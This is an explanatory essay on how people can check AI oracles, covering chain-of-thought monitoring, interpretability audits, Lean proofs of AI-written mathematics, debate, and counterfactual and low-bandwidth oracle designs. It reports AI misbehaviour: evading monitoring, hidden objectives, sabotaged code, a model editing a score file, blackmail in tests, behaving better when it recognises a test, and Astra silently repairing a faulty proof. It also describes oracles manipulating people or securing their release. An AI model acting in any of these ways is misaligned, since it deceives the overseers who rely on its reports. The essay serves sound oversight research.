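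OpenAI says that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. It also found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text. These results are somewhat reassuring, but the evidence that Astra behaves better comes from evaluations, and Astra can do badly in those without being detected. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

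Astra's design raises a separate concern. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*, explains that part of the network feeds its output back through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. This saves computing power, but people can't read the numbers these steps produce. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to the design, and OpenAI's overview doesn't attribute the decrease to the design.

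Several experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models no longer reason in words at all. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, reading the agents' written reasoning was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a network while it runs. They look for an internal pattern that corresponds to a concept, then alter the pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

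In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a tool of this kind in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It lists words that a model is disposed to write, now or later. At each layer of the network, the model's state is a long list of numbers, h. The researchers calculated how a tiny change in each number would affect the numbers in the final layer, which determine the next word. They averaged the results over a thousand texts to get a table of multipliers, J, for that layer. To read a state, they multiply it by J and then by W, the table the model uses to turn its final numbers into a score for each word:

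word scores = W × J × h

The full formula also rescales the numbers. The words with the highest scores give a rough description of the state.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, gives an example in which Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Partway through the network, "spider" scores highly, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. To test whether this was just a side effect of the real calculation, the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the model answered 6 instead of 8.

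The tool also gives some evidence against Sarkar's view that language models can't explain themselves. The researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was active before Claude answered, and when they swapped in the pattern for "rugby", Claude said rugby. So some of a model's reports about itself depend on the state they describe.

Such reports can still miss most of what produced an answer, because these patterns account for less than a tenth of the network's activity. While Claude was processing a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then identified the language as French, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. The pattern that determined its report was separate from whatever made it write Spanish. A chatbot's explanation of why it gave certain advice could be wrong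 for the same reason.

### The search for a concealed objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective in a language model. They trained the model to seek high ratings from the automated systems that score answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. The model exploited known quirks in those systems, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

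Four teams then had up to three days to look for worrying behaviour and its cause, without knowing what the researchers had done. Three teams had the model's training data and *white-box access*, meaning they could examine its internal parameters and computations. All three found the objective. The fourth team had *black-box access*, meaning it could only question the model and see its answers, and it did not find the objective.

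The successful teams used interpretability, searches of the training data, and attempts to trick the model into revealing what it was hiding, so their success doesn't show that looking inside the model was enough. The teams could also find documents about the scoring systems' quirks in the training data. Only one team was limited to black-box access, so its failure may have been bad luck.

Gurnee and colleagues' tool has since produced similar clues from models' internal states. It found the words "reward" and "bias" in a model that researchers had trained to get high scores from flawed scoring systems. In another model, which had learned to write subtly sabotaged code, it found "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of a reply, even when the request was ordinary and the code looked unremarkable. It found no such words in an unmodified model.

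Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found a fault in it that nobody had planted. Auditors asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. The tool showed that the pattern for "manipulation" became active as the model typed the false figures. This helped to show that the edit was probably not an honest mistake, but anyone who compared the old file with the new one could have found the edit itself.

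Inspection can also show that a good test result is less reassuring than it looks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never used blackmail in a scenario where earlier Claude models sometimes had, but internal patterns associated with "fake" and "fictional" were active before it wrote anything. When researchers suppressed these patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Earlier tests had found only that models behaved better when they wrote that they were being tested. Changing the model's internal state directly gives stronger evidence that recognising the test improved its behaviour, though suppressing the patterns may have had other effects too.

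### Planted faults and natural ones

Success with planted faults doesn't show how often inspection would find natural ones. Researchers who plant a fault usually give the model a goal that people can describe in a few words. Gurnee and colleagues call their tool approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, typically a word or part of one. The hospital program that sends some heart patients home a day early may just have slightly wrong weights, without any pattern for "secretly" or "fraud".

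Auditors looking for a planted fault also know that one exists. Suppose that ten in every 1,000 models have a serious hidden fault, and that an inspection catches 90% of planted faults but also flags about 5% of sound models. If it works as well on natural faults, it will flag nine faulty models and about 50 sound ones, so most alarms will be false. It will clear about 941 models, one of them faulty, so the risk that a cleared model has such a fault falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

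But if the inspection catches only 30% of natural faults, it will clear seven faulty models, and the risk falls only to about 0.7%. An auditor who tested the method only on planted faults would not know which figure to believe. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Theoretical work also shows that some planted faults could escape any feasible inspection.

### Cross-examining an oracle

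In an article for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a mathematician who works on genomes, suggest relying less on looking inside the machine. They point out that people can't inspect each other's brains and often invent reasons for their actions without realising it. People still learn whom to trust by asking for reasons, changing an assumption to see how the answer changes, and pointing out contradictions. Chater and Myers want users to question AI systems in the same way throughout their use, not just before release.

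Asking the same question more than once can expose bad answers. If a chatbot tells a shopkeeper on Monday that her shipment needs an export licence and on Tuesday that the same shipment doesn't, at least one answer is wrong. She will learn more by asking in separate conversations, because within a single conversation the chatbot can see its earlier answers and easily stay consistent with them.

A user also learns more by changing an assumption herself than by asking the chatbot whether it mattered. If she asked whether the customer's nationality affected the advice, the reply would be another exoplanation. It would be better to open a new conversation, change only the nationality, and compare the answers, repeating this a few times because a chatbot's answers to the same question vary.

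However, answers can be consistent and still be wrong. A chatbot that had learned from an outdated list of restricted goods might give her the same wrong answer every time, with sensible reasons. Chater and Myers accept that a capable system could pass all their checks and still be unreliable, or even be trying to deceive its users. Yampolskiy feared that an advanced AI could tailor false explanations to what a particular person can understand. If users judge a system by how well it defends its answers, they will rate the most persuasive system highest, whether or not it is right.

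A chatbot's response to criticism is also hard to interpret. If it withdraws an answer when the shopkeeper objects, it may have found a mistake, or it may give way to anyone who objects. She could find out by objecting to an answer she already knows is correct. But she doesn't know the correct answer about the export licence, and she would do better to read the regulations than to keep questioning the chatbot.

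## Can people check answers they could not have produced?

People can often check an answer they could never have found, provided it comes with something they can test. The shopkeeper could settle her question about the export licence by reading the regulations, which already contained the answer. When an oracle's answer isn't written down anywhere else, any check has to start from the answer itself, and some answers are far easier to check than others.

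### Finding and checking

Suppose a student wants to find two numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051. If she tries dividing by each prime number in turn, she will find 83 on the 23rd try. If a stranger tells her that the answer is 83 × 97, she can confirm it with one multiplication. She doesn't need to know how he found the numbers or whether he is honest. For a 600-digit number, an ordinary computer can still multiply the factors in a fraction of a second, but finding them by any published method could take it far longer than her lifetime.

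Similarly, finding a school timetable that suits every teacher and room can take weeks, but anyone can check a finished one by looking for clashes. In the shopkeeper's formula, checks like these take little effort (low c) and catch nearly every error (high d), so they are worth making even when little is at stake.

A minister who asks an oracle whether a pension reform will succeed over the next twenty years has no such check. She can't wait twenty years before deciding. Even if she could, she would see only what happened with the reform, and would have to guess what would have happened without it. She could look up the birth rates and wages that the oracle cites for its forecast, but the forecast could still be wrong if they were all accurate.

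For some yes-or-no questions, only a yes is easy to check. A driver might ask an oracle whether she can visit 15 addresses on a route under 100 miles long. If the oracle gives her such a route, she can add up the distances. If it replies that no such route exists, it would have to show her that every possible route is too long, and she could visit the addresses in over a trillion different orders.

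### Proofs that a program can check

A mathematical proof lets readers check a result they would never have thought of, because each step follows from earlier ones. But published proofs leave out steps that specialists consider obvious, and a referee can spend months deciding whether a gap is harmless.

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs and doesn't allow gaps. In Lean, a widely used one, the author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small part of the program, the kernel, then checks that every step applies one of a short list of logical rules to something already established. An author can postpone a step by writing "sorry" in its place, but Lean will then report that the proof is incomplete. Lean rejects a proof if even one step is bad, so it doesn't matter whether the author was a careful professor or an AI that guessed a million times.

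People still have to trust the kernel and the computer it runs on. The kernel of HOL Light, an older proof assistant, has only about 400 lines of code, which one person can read. Lean's kernel has several thousand lines, but programmers have written separate checkers for Lean proofs. A bug in one checker probably won't be in the others, although the students who wrote 27 versions of one program in 1986 did make some of the same mistakes.

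Ordinary mathematical software is harder to trust. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, treat computer algebra systems, the programs that scientists use to solve equations, as primitive oracles for mathematics. Such a program looks like a single system but is really a large collection of separate procedures, and they can produce errors when they work together. One program went wrong on an equation containing a fraction. A simple equation of this kind is

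(x − 1)² / (x − 1) = 0

A program that simplifies the fraction to x − 1 before solving the equation will report the solution x = 1. But at x = 1 the original fraction is 0/0, which has no value, so the equation has no solution.

Their other example is the integral of xⁿ, for which the program gives xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1). Finding an integral can be hard, but anyone who has learned basic calculus can check this one by differentiating it, which gives xⁿ again. The formula fails only when n is −1, because it then divides by zero, and the right answer is the natural logarithm of x. Someone could use the formula for years, checking it for n = 2 or n = 7, without meeting the exception.

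Errors like these can get into a proof if the proof assistant hands its algebra to another program. Sarma and Hay describe a proof that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number from 5 upwards. The proof assistant Isabelle did the logic, and the algebra program Maple multiplied out (n + 1)⁵. Neither could complete the proof alone. If Maple had made a mistake, the result could have been wrong even though all of Isabelle's steps were valid. Rebuilding the algebra inside the proof assistant would remove this risk, but existing algebra systems took "many hundred man-years" to build. Sarma and Hay also worry that a superintelligent oracle could exploit such faults to mislead its users.

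### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel checks only the statement that somebody typed in. Take the twin prime conjecture, which has resisted generations of mathematicians. It holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Someone might translate it like this:

for every n, there are two different primes p and q, both greater than n, such that (p − q)² ≤ 4

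In ordinary arithmetic this is a fair translation, because squaring the difference means it doesn't matter which prime is larger. But Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so by convention Lean gives 0 when it subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one. For the primes 5 and 101, ordinary arithmetic gives (5 − 101)² = 9,216, while Lean gives 0² = 0.

The proof is now easy. There are infinitely many primes, so we can choose two greater than n and call the smaller one p and the larger one q. Lean calculates p − q as 0, which is less than 4. Lean would correctly accept this proof, but the proof has nothing to do with twin primes.

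A person who knows Lean could find the mistake by trying the statement on 5 and 101 and noticing that they count as a close pair, even if she couldn't prove anything about primes. A proof assistant therefore makes the human check much shorter but doesn't remove the need for it. Somebody still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but can leave the proof to the kernel.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

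The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether the equations allow a fluid that starts off moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an unreleased model had found a case in which a fluid starts at rest, is pushed by a smooth force, and forms a whirlpool that grows thinner and faster without limit while its energy stays finite. The official problem allows such a force, but the result doesn't settle whether a fluid could do the same without one.

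About 10,000 copies of the model worked on the problem in parallel for 88 hours. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and verify a proof in Lean. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* explains that, before the prize can be awarded, the proof must appear in an approved academic outlet, withstand at least two years of scrutiny and gain broad acceptance.

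The Lean check has given mathematicians confidence in the result, according to Quanta Magazine. But they have learned little from the result so far. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford described how hard it was to get any human understanding from the 166-page manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said "the paper is not written for humans", though he thought it might help the field after serious rewriting. For now it is a clear case of Zittrain's intellectual debt, because mathematicians have good reason to believe the answer but can't say much about why it is true.

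The written proof and the Lean proof also differ. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares parts of the two. The written proof bounds the size of a certain function using four more derivatives of another function than the bound covers. The closest result in Lean needs five more, so it is a weaker claim. The Lean proof also uses a different argument to reach a different bound on the effect of pressure.

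This can happen because Lean accepts any valid proof of the theorem, whether or not it follows the written one. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a simple example, the claim that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1

Astra was given a faulty proof of a true claim and asked to write it in Lean. The proof factorised the left-hand side as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and returned a valid proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted it might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

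Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof may provide no confidence in OpenAI's written proof, which needs the same peer review as any other, though they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. "No confidence" seems too strong, since a written proof is more likely to be right if its theorem is true than if it is false. Someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down can rely on the Lean proof, provided that its statement is a faithful translation. But it isn't enough for a mathematician who wants to reuse the written bound with four derivatives, because Lean checked only the version with five.

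They also prove that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities in mathematical writing in every case. Like Yampolskiy's argument about compression, this result concerns the hardest cases and doesn't show that any particular theorem is difficult to translate.

### The 722 manuscripts

A month later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. A mathematician quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) said a human who had done this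 would immediately receive a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

OpenAI said it had formal proofs of 300 main results from 719 manuscripts, or about 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). It described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some of the results without formal proofs could contain errors. OpenAI had been more cautious in August, when it announced solutions to ten open problems with complete Lean proofs of all ten, according to Quartz.

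The 42% did not settle the matter for the formalised results either. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, noted four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Until somebody does, any of them could contain a mistake like the one about twin primes. Such mistakes are probably less common than my example suggests, since experts are used to Lean's conventions. Reading 300 statements is also much less work than reading 300 proofs.

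The first errors were found within a day. A wrong sign invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others had borrowed from it, so OpenAI withdrew all three. It also corrected proofs, claims and assumptions in 14 others. It isn't clear who found the wrong sign. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit discovered the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

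The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the manuscripts, and the 17 withdrawn or revised are 2.4%. Neither figure is an estimate of the error rate, because hardly anyone had read most of the manuscripts by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs.

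Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, to help referees decide how suspicious to be. If the model recognised most of these failures, its claims of success would deserve more trust than if it had confidently produced thousands of bad proofs that OpenAI then threw away.

The early reports contain first impressions, not completed reviews confirming that the solutions are correct. Roman Sauer, a mathematician who contributed to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised one of his own techniques in the solutions to two very different problems and called them deeply creative. He is well placed to judge, so his reaction is some evidence that the arguments are real mathematics. But recognising a proof's main idea doesn't require checking every step, and a proof with an excellent idea can still fail because of a wrong sign.

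### More results than readers

Journals depend on a few specialists who read new proofs slowly and usually without pay. This system already looked fragile in February 2026, when a challenge called First Proof gave AI systems ten research problems. Experts soon began to question solutions that had looked credible at first, and Scientific American expected the experts to need days to vet them properly. OpenAI, which had entered the challenge, acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review".

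The October release contained over seventy times as many manuscripts as First Proof had problems. OpenAI estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If a referee needs two working weeks (80 hours) to check one result, a single copy of the model could produce about 27 in that time. At that rate, one person would need 840 weeks, or about 16 years, to check the roughly 420 manuscripts without formal proofs. The world's mathematicians could share that work, but only a handful may be able to judge any given paper, and OpenAI could release another batch next month.

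Referees will therefore have to choose what to read. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area, number theory, and found only seven relevant. Just one of those seven had a Lean proof. A paper that interests nobody may stay unread, which does little harm until another paper relies on it. The three withdrawn manuscripts show how this could happen, since two failed because of a mistake in the third.

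Editors have traditionally saved time by rejecting badly written papers. This works less well with AI, because an unreadable manuscript can contain a correct proof, as the Navier–Stokes paper probably does. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as an editor, he would have rejected it. The same mathematician asked an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about the release, and its reply described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". A reader who can't judge the proof can't tell which of the two models is right.

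Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. This seems the best rule for mathematics when a formal proof is feasible. It makes the producer do most of the checking, which is also the remedy that follows from the argument about AI debt. The 17 hours of computing for the Navier–Stokes theorem is little compared with two years of scrutiny. Referees would still have to check the statements and decide which results are worth understanding. They could use random sampling to estimate how many of the remaining proofs are wrong, but not which ones.

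If they do neither, mathematicians may gradually start to cite results that nobody has read, which would mean using AI as an oracle in the subject where people had the best means of avoiding it.

### Two advisers and a judge

Outside mathematics, few answers come with a proof that Lean could check. But a person who can't check an answer may still be able to check an objection to it. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the bound with four derivatives, it pointed them to the mismatch in under four minutes. They didn't have to trust the model, because they could compare the two passages themselves.

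In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way for people to judge answers they could not have produced. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person who knows less than either decides which has won. Each system tries to win, so it has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The method works if it is harder to defend a false claim than to refute one.

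The delivery driver could use two rival systems to check a claim that no route under 100 miles exists. If one system makes the claim, the other can disprove it by producing such a route, and she can add up the distances to confirm it. If the rival is good at finding routes and fails to find one, the claim is probably true.

A harder example is the claim by Yampolskiy's imaginary chess program that sacrificing its queen forced checkmate in 12 moves. The judge can't follow all the ways the game could go, and a single adviser who showed her one winning game would prove little, because the opponent might have replied differently. In a debate, a second system plays the opponent. If the claim is true, the first system will deliver checkmate within 12 moves however the second replies. If it is false, a perfect second player will find replies that avoid checkmate. The judge therefore only needs to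 know the rules of chess and watch one game to check the claim.

Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. They assume that the judge works in *polynomial time*, meaning her effort grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. With one adviser, she can settle questions in the class NP, where every "yes" has short evidence she can check, like the driver's route. With two debaters who play perfectly, she can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it includes much more.

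The case for debate assumes perfect play, which includes the honest system being able to find the flaws in its opponent's argument. Suppose a dishonest system supports its answer with a calculation of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither system knows which. The honest system can object that there must be a mistake somewhere, but can't point to it. A judge who checks one step at random has a 99.9% chance of picking a sound one. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020 and called such arguments obfuscated arguments.

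In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way for one system to challenge another's claim without finding the exact mistake. One system breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The researchers proved that an honest system can win this debate without vastly more computing power than its opponent. But the proof applies only to arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities, and it is hard to know which real arguments qualify.

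### Does debate work in practice?

The early experiments were encouraging. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could read and quote the stories, and each defended one of two possible answers. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

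Some of this improvement may come from getting information of any kind, so it is better to compare debate with consulting a single adviser. Julian Michael and colleagues did this in a 2023 experiment with similar questions and human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after consulting one adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

The judges in these experiments could have answered most of the questions themselves if they had read the story. But someone who consults an oracle about a hard problem may have all the facts and still be unable to work out the answer. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested both situations, with weaker models judging stronger ones. On every type of task, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who argued for a randomly assigned answer. When judges lacked the text, debate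 also beat having no adviser. But when they had the same information as the debaters, as in mathematics and logic problems, debate wasn't reliably better than letting the judge answer alone.

Later results are modest as well. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge disputed factual claims about Covid-19 and climate change. Their judgements were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate between two AI advisers than after a conversation with one. On the Covid claims, people who already held mainstream views gained up to 15.2 points, while sceptics, who were more likely to start out wrong, gained 4.7. Human judges did better than guessing, but their overall accuracy was only 70.1%.

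Also in 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed as a system's advantage over its overseer grew. They measured this advantage on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games out of eleven. With a gap of that size, they estimated that oversight through debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, even with a chain of intermediate systems to help. Their estimates for the other three tests were between 9% and 14%.

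The systems in these experiments are now well behind the best available. Better debaters may find more of each other's mistakes, but they may also be better at persuading a judge who hasn't improved.

Yampolskiy objects to debate because he fears that an AI could tailor false explanations to its listener. He finds it surprising that anyone would propose making people the targets of competing explanations. A debate gives two systems a reason to study the judge's weaknesses that they might not otherwise have had.

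Supporters of debate can reply that a single adviser can also manipulate people, with nobody to point it out. Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate when the researchers selected for more persuasive debaters, which is the opposite of what Yampolskiy's objection would predict. But their judges could see which quotations really came from the story, so a debater who invented evidence got caught. The minister with the pension reform would have no such way to catch a persuasive but mistaken forecast. The objection is strongest when the debaters disagree about something nobody can look up, which is also where there is the least evidence that debate works.

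### Experts who know the question

Another option is to have the people who know most about a question judge the AI's work. Suppose two biologists have spent three years working out why the fish in a bay died off, but haven't published their answer. They give an AI the same question and data. It returns a tidy paper that blames overfishing, and they reject it within an hour because they know the boats' catch records are unreliable for two of the years.

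The biologists could judge the answer so quickly only because they had already done the work and could have written a good paper themselves, though they might be harsh on a rival answer to their own question. Some of the mathematicians behind First Proof had a similar advantage, since according to OpenAI at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the people who set them found solutions. An expert who had spent years on the Navier–Stokes problem was in a much worse position when she opened a 166-page proof that no human had written.

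## Can an oracle be built so that it has no reason to mislead?

Developers can remove some of an oracle's reasons to mislead people, mainly by changing what they reward it for. A mathematician facing a 166-page proof that no human wrote would then have less reason to suspect deliberate deception. She would still have to worry about honest mistakes, and about whether the developers had really built the system they described.

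### Forecasts that make themselves true

An oracle that only answers questions can still change events, because people act on its answers. The sociologist Robert Merton, who popularised the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, used a bank run as his example. A bank lends out most of its customers' money, so it can't repay them all at once. If enough customers expect the bank to fail and withdraw their savings, it fails, even if it was sound before they did.

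Suppose an oracle publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run this month. With no forecast, the probability is 10%. A forecast of 10% doesn't change that, but higher forecasts frighten depositors, and a forecast of 99% leads nearly all of them to withdraw their money.

The developers want accurate forecasts, so they reward the oracle with a score. They count a run as 1 and no run as 0, and write p for the forecast:

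score = 1 − (outcome − p)²

If the true probability of a run is q, the average score is

1 − (p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The first penalty, (p − q)², is for giving the wrong probability. The second, q(1 − q), is for uncertainty, and it shrinks to zero as the outcome becomes certain. A forecaster who can't affect q does best by setting p equal to q, and a score with this property is a *proper scoring rule*. But this oracle can affect q, so it can also reduce the second penalty by making a run more certain.

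| Forecast | Chance of a run if people read it | Average score if people read it | Average score if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 98% | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.99 | 0.12 |

Forecasts of a 10% and a 99% chance of a bank run both turn out to be accurate. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) calls such a forecast a *fixed point*, because it equals the probability the forecaster expects after making it. The 99% forecast scores higher only because a near-certain event is easier to predict. An oracle that picks the highest-scoring answer will therefore cause a run that probably wouldn't have happened if it had forecast 10%, and its track record will look excellent.

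The highest-scoring forecast can also be one the oracle knows to be wrong. Suppose that a forecast of 94% makes a bank run certain, while anything higher prompts the government to guarantee deposits, which prevents the run. The oracle then scores 1 − 0.06², or about 0.996, by publishing 94% even though it is certain that a run will follow. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), the best-scoring forecasts are typically unstable in this way.

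Developers could produce such an oracle by accident. *Joint Scoring Rules* mentions two ways this could happen. A system could learn to search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score, or economic competition could favor such an oracle. If one company's oracle publishes 10% for banks like this and another's publishes 99%, customers who compare their records will find the second more accurate and may drop the first.

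### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed two designs to deal with such incentives. They assumed a worst case in which an arbitrarily intelligent oracle tries to get as much reward as possible. At least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from confinement, after which it could give itself the maximum reward.

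Their first design is the *counterfactual oracle*. It works like this:

1. Someone asks a question, and the oracle gives an answer that nobody can see yet.
2. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. Suppose this happens once in 100 questions.
3. If the draw erases the answer, no person ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome, scores the answer and rewards the oracle.
4. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

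The reward is therefore

R = I × S(F, o)

where S is a proper scoring rule, F is the outcome, o is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 if the draw erased the answer and 0 if it didn't.

For the bank forecast, the average reward is 0.01 times the score in the last column of the table. A forecast of 10% earns 0.0091, while 99% earns only 0.0012. The depositors' reactions don't affect this average, because the oracle earns zero whenever they read the forecast, whatever they do next. For the same reason, it earns nothing by persuading someone to release the oracle. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows this in a diagram of causes and effects, where no arrow leads from the actual state of the world to the oracle's reward.

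People can use the other 99 answers because the oracle has to answer before the draw. If it could predict which answers people would read, it would have no incentive to make those accurate.

The design works only for questions whose answers a machine can score without anyone having read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if, after an erasure, somebody tries the treatment and records the result. A question about whether a manager's criticism was unfair has no outcome to score, and the minister's question about her pension reform would take twenty years to score.

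After an erasure, people also mustn't put the same question to a second oracle. Otherwise the first oracle might predict that they will, and its answer would then describe what happens after they read the second oracle's reply. The oracle also learns slowly, because it gets feedback only from erased answers. If one answer in 100 is erased, it needs about 50,000 questions to collect 500 scores. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. This avoids wasting real answers, but the answers then depend on how well the imagined world matches the real one.

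### An answer about the wrong world

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction, so its answer may be wrong for the people who do read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 without a forecast therefore made

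0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8

after the oracle correctly predicted 6 for the world without one. With training, the network's error on erased forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. To be right after publication, it would have had to forecast 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

Heitzig's main objection, in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (2026), is that anyone who has read the answer knows that the assumption behind it is false. How much this matters depends on why they asked. A regulator who wants to know which banks will fail unless she steps in needs a forecast for a world where nobody has been warned, and she hopes to prevent the failures it predicts. An investor who wants to know next year's profit needs a forecast that accounts for its own effect.

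Economists proved in 1954 that if people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast will still be right once it is published. But there may be several such forecasts, as with the bank's 10% and 99%. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that probability correct. He argues that "choosing among them is an act", and that a capable system could learn to choose according to its own preferences.

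He would have the oracle report a set of probabilities, calculated by a rule fixed in advance. In simple cases, this is a range from what would happen without a forecast to the value the forecast would approach if it were repeatedly published and corrected for people's reaction. For the company, the forecast starts at 6, then rises to 7.8, 8.88 and so on towards 10.5, so the oracle would answer "between 6 and 10.5". For the bank, the forecast starts at 10% and stays there.

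This rule removes the choice, but the oracle must still estimate how people would react to forecasts it never publishes. Heitzig leaves open how it could learn to do that, since only published forecasts have outcomes to learn from.

### Answers from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design is the *low-bandwidth oracle*. People write a list of answers they consider safe to read, and the oracle can only pick from that list. It may still have a reason to give the answer that would get it released, but that answer isn't on the list.

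The length of the list limits how much information the oracle can convey. One choice from a list of m answers carries at most

log₂ m bits

A yes-or-no answer carries 1 bit of information, a choice from 32 answers carries 5, and a choice from 1,024 carries 10. A free-form message of 100 characters, using only letters and spaces, could be any of 27¹⁰⁰ messages and carry about 475 bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest message that could do harm and keeping every answer shorter than that.

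Short answers can add up to a long message. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one message from over a million. So the developers must reward each answer separately, to give the oracle no reason to give a worse answer now to set up a later one. Using two oracles doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose people think 5 bits is the safe limit but need one of 1,024 answers, which takes 10 bits, so they ask each of two oracles for half of it. They are safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. But if they can only judge the two halves together, each oracle could supply half of a harmful message, and both would gain when it worked.

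A short list doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts either. Suppose the bank oracle can answer only "run" or "no run", and is rewarded for being right. If "run" frightens depositors as much as the 99% forecast did, it will be right 99% of the time, while "no run" will be right 90% of the time. The reward therefore favors "run", and that one-bit answer is enough to bring down the bank. So the design suits questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle stayed silent.

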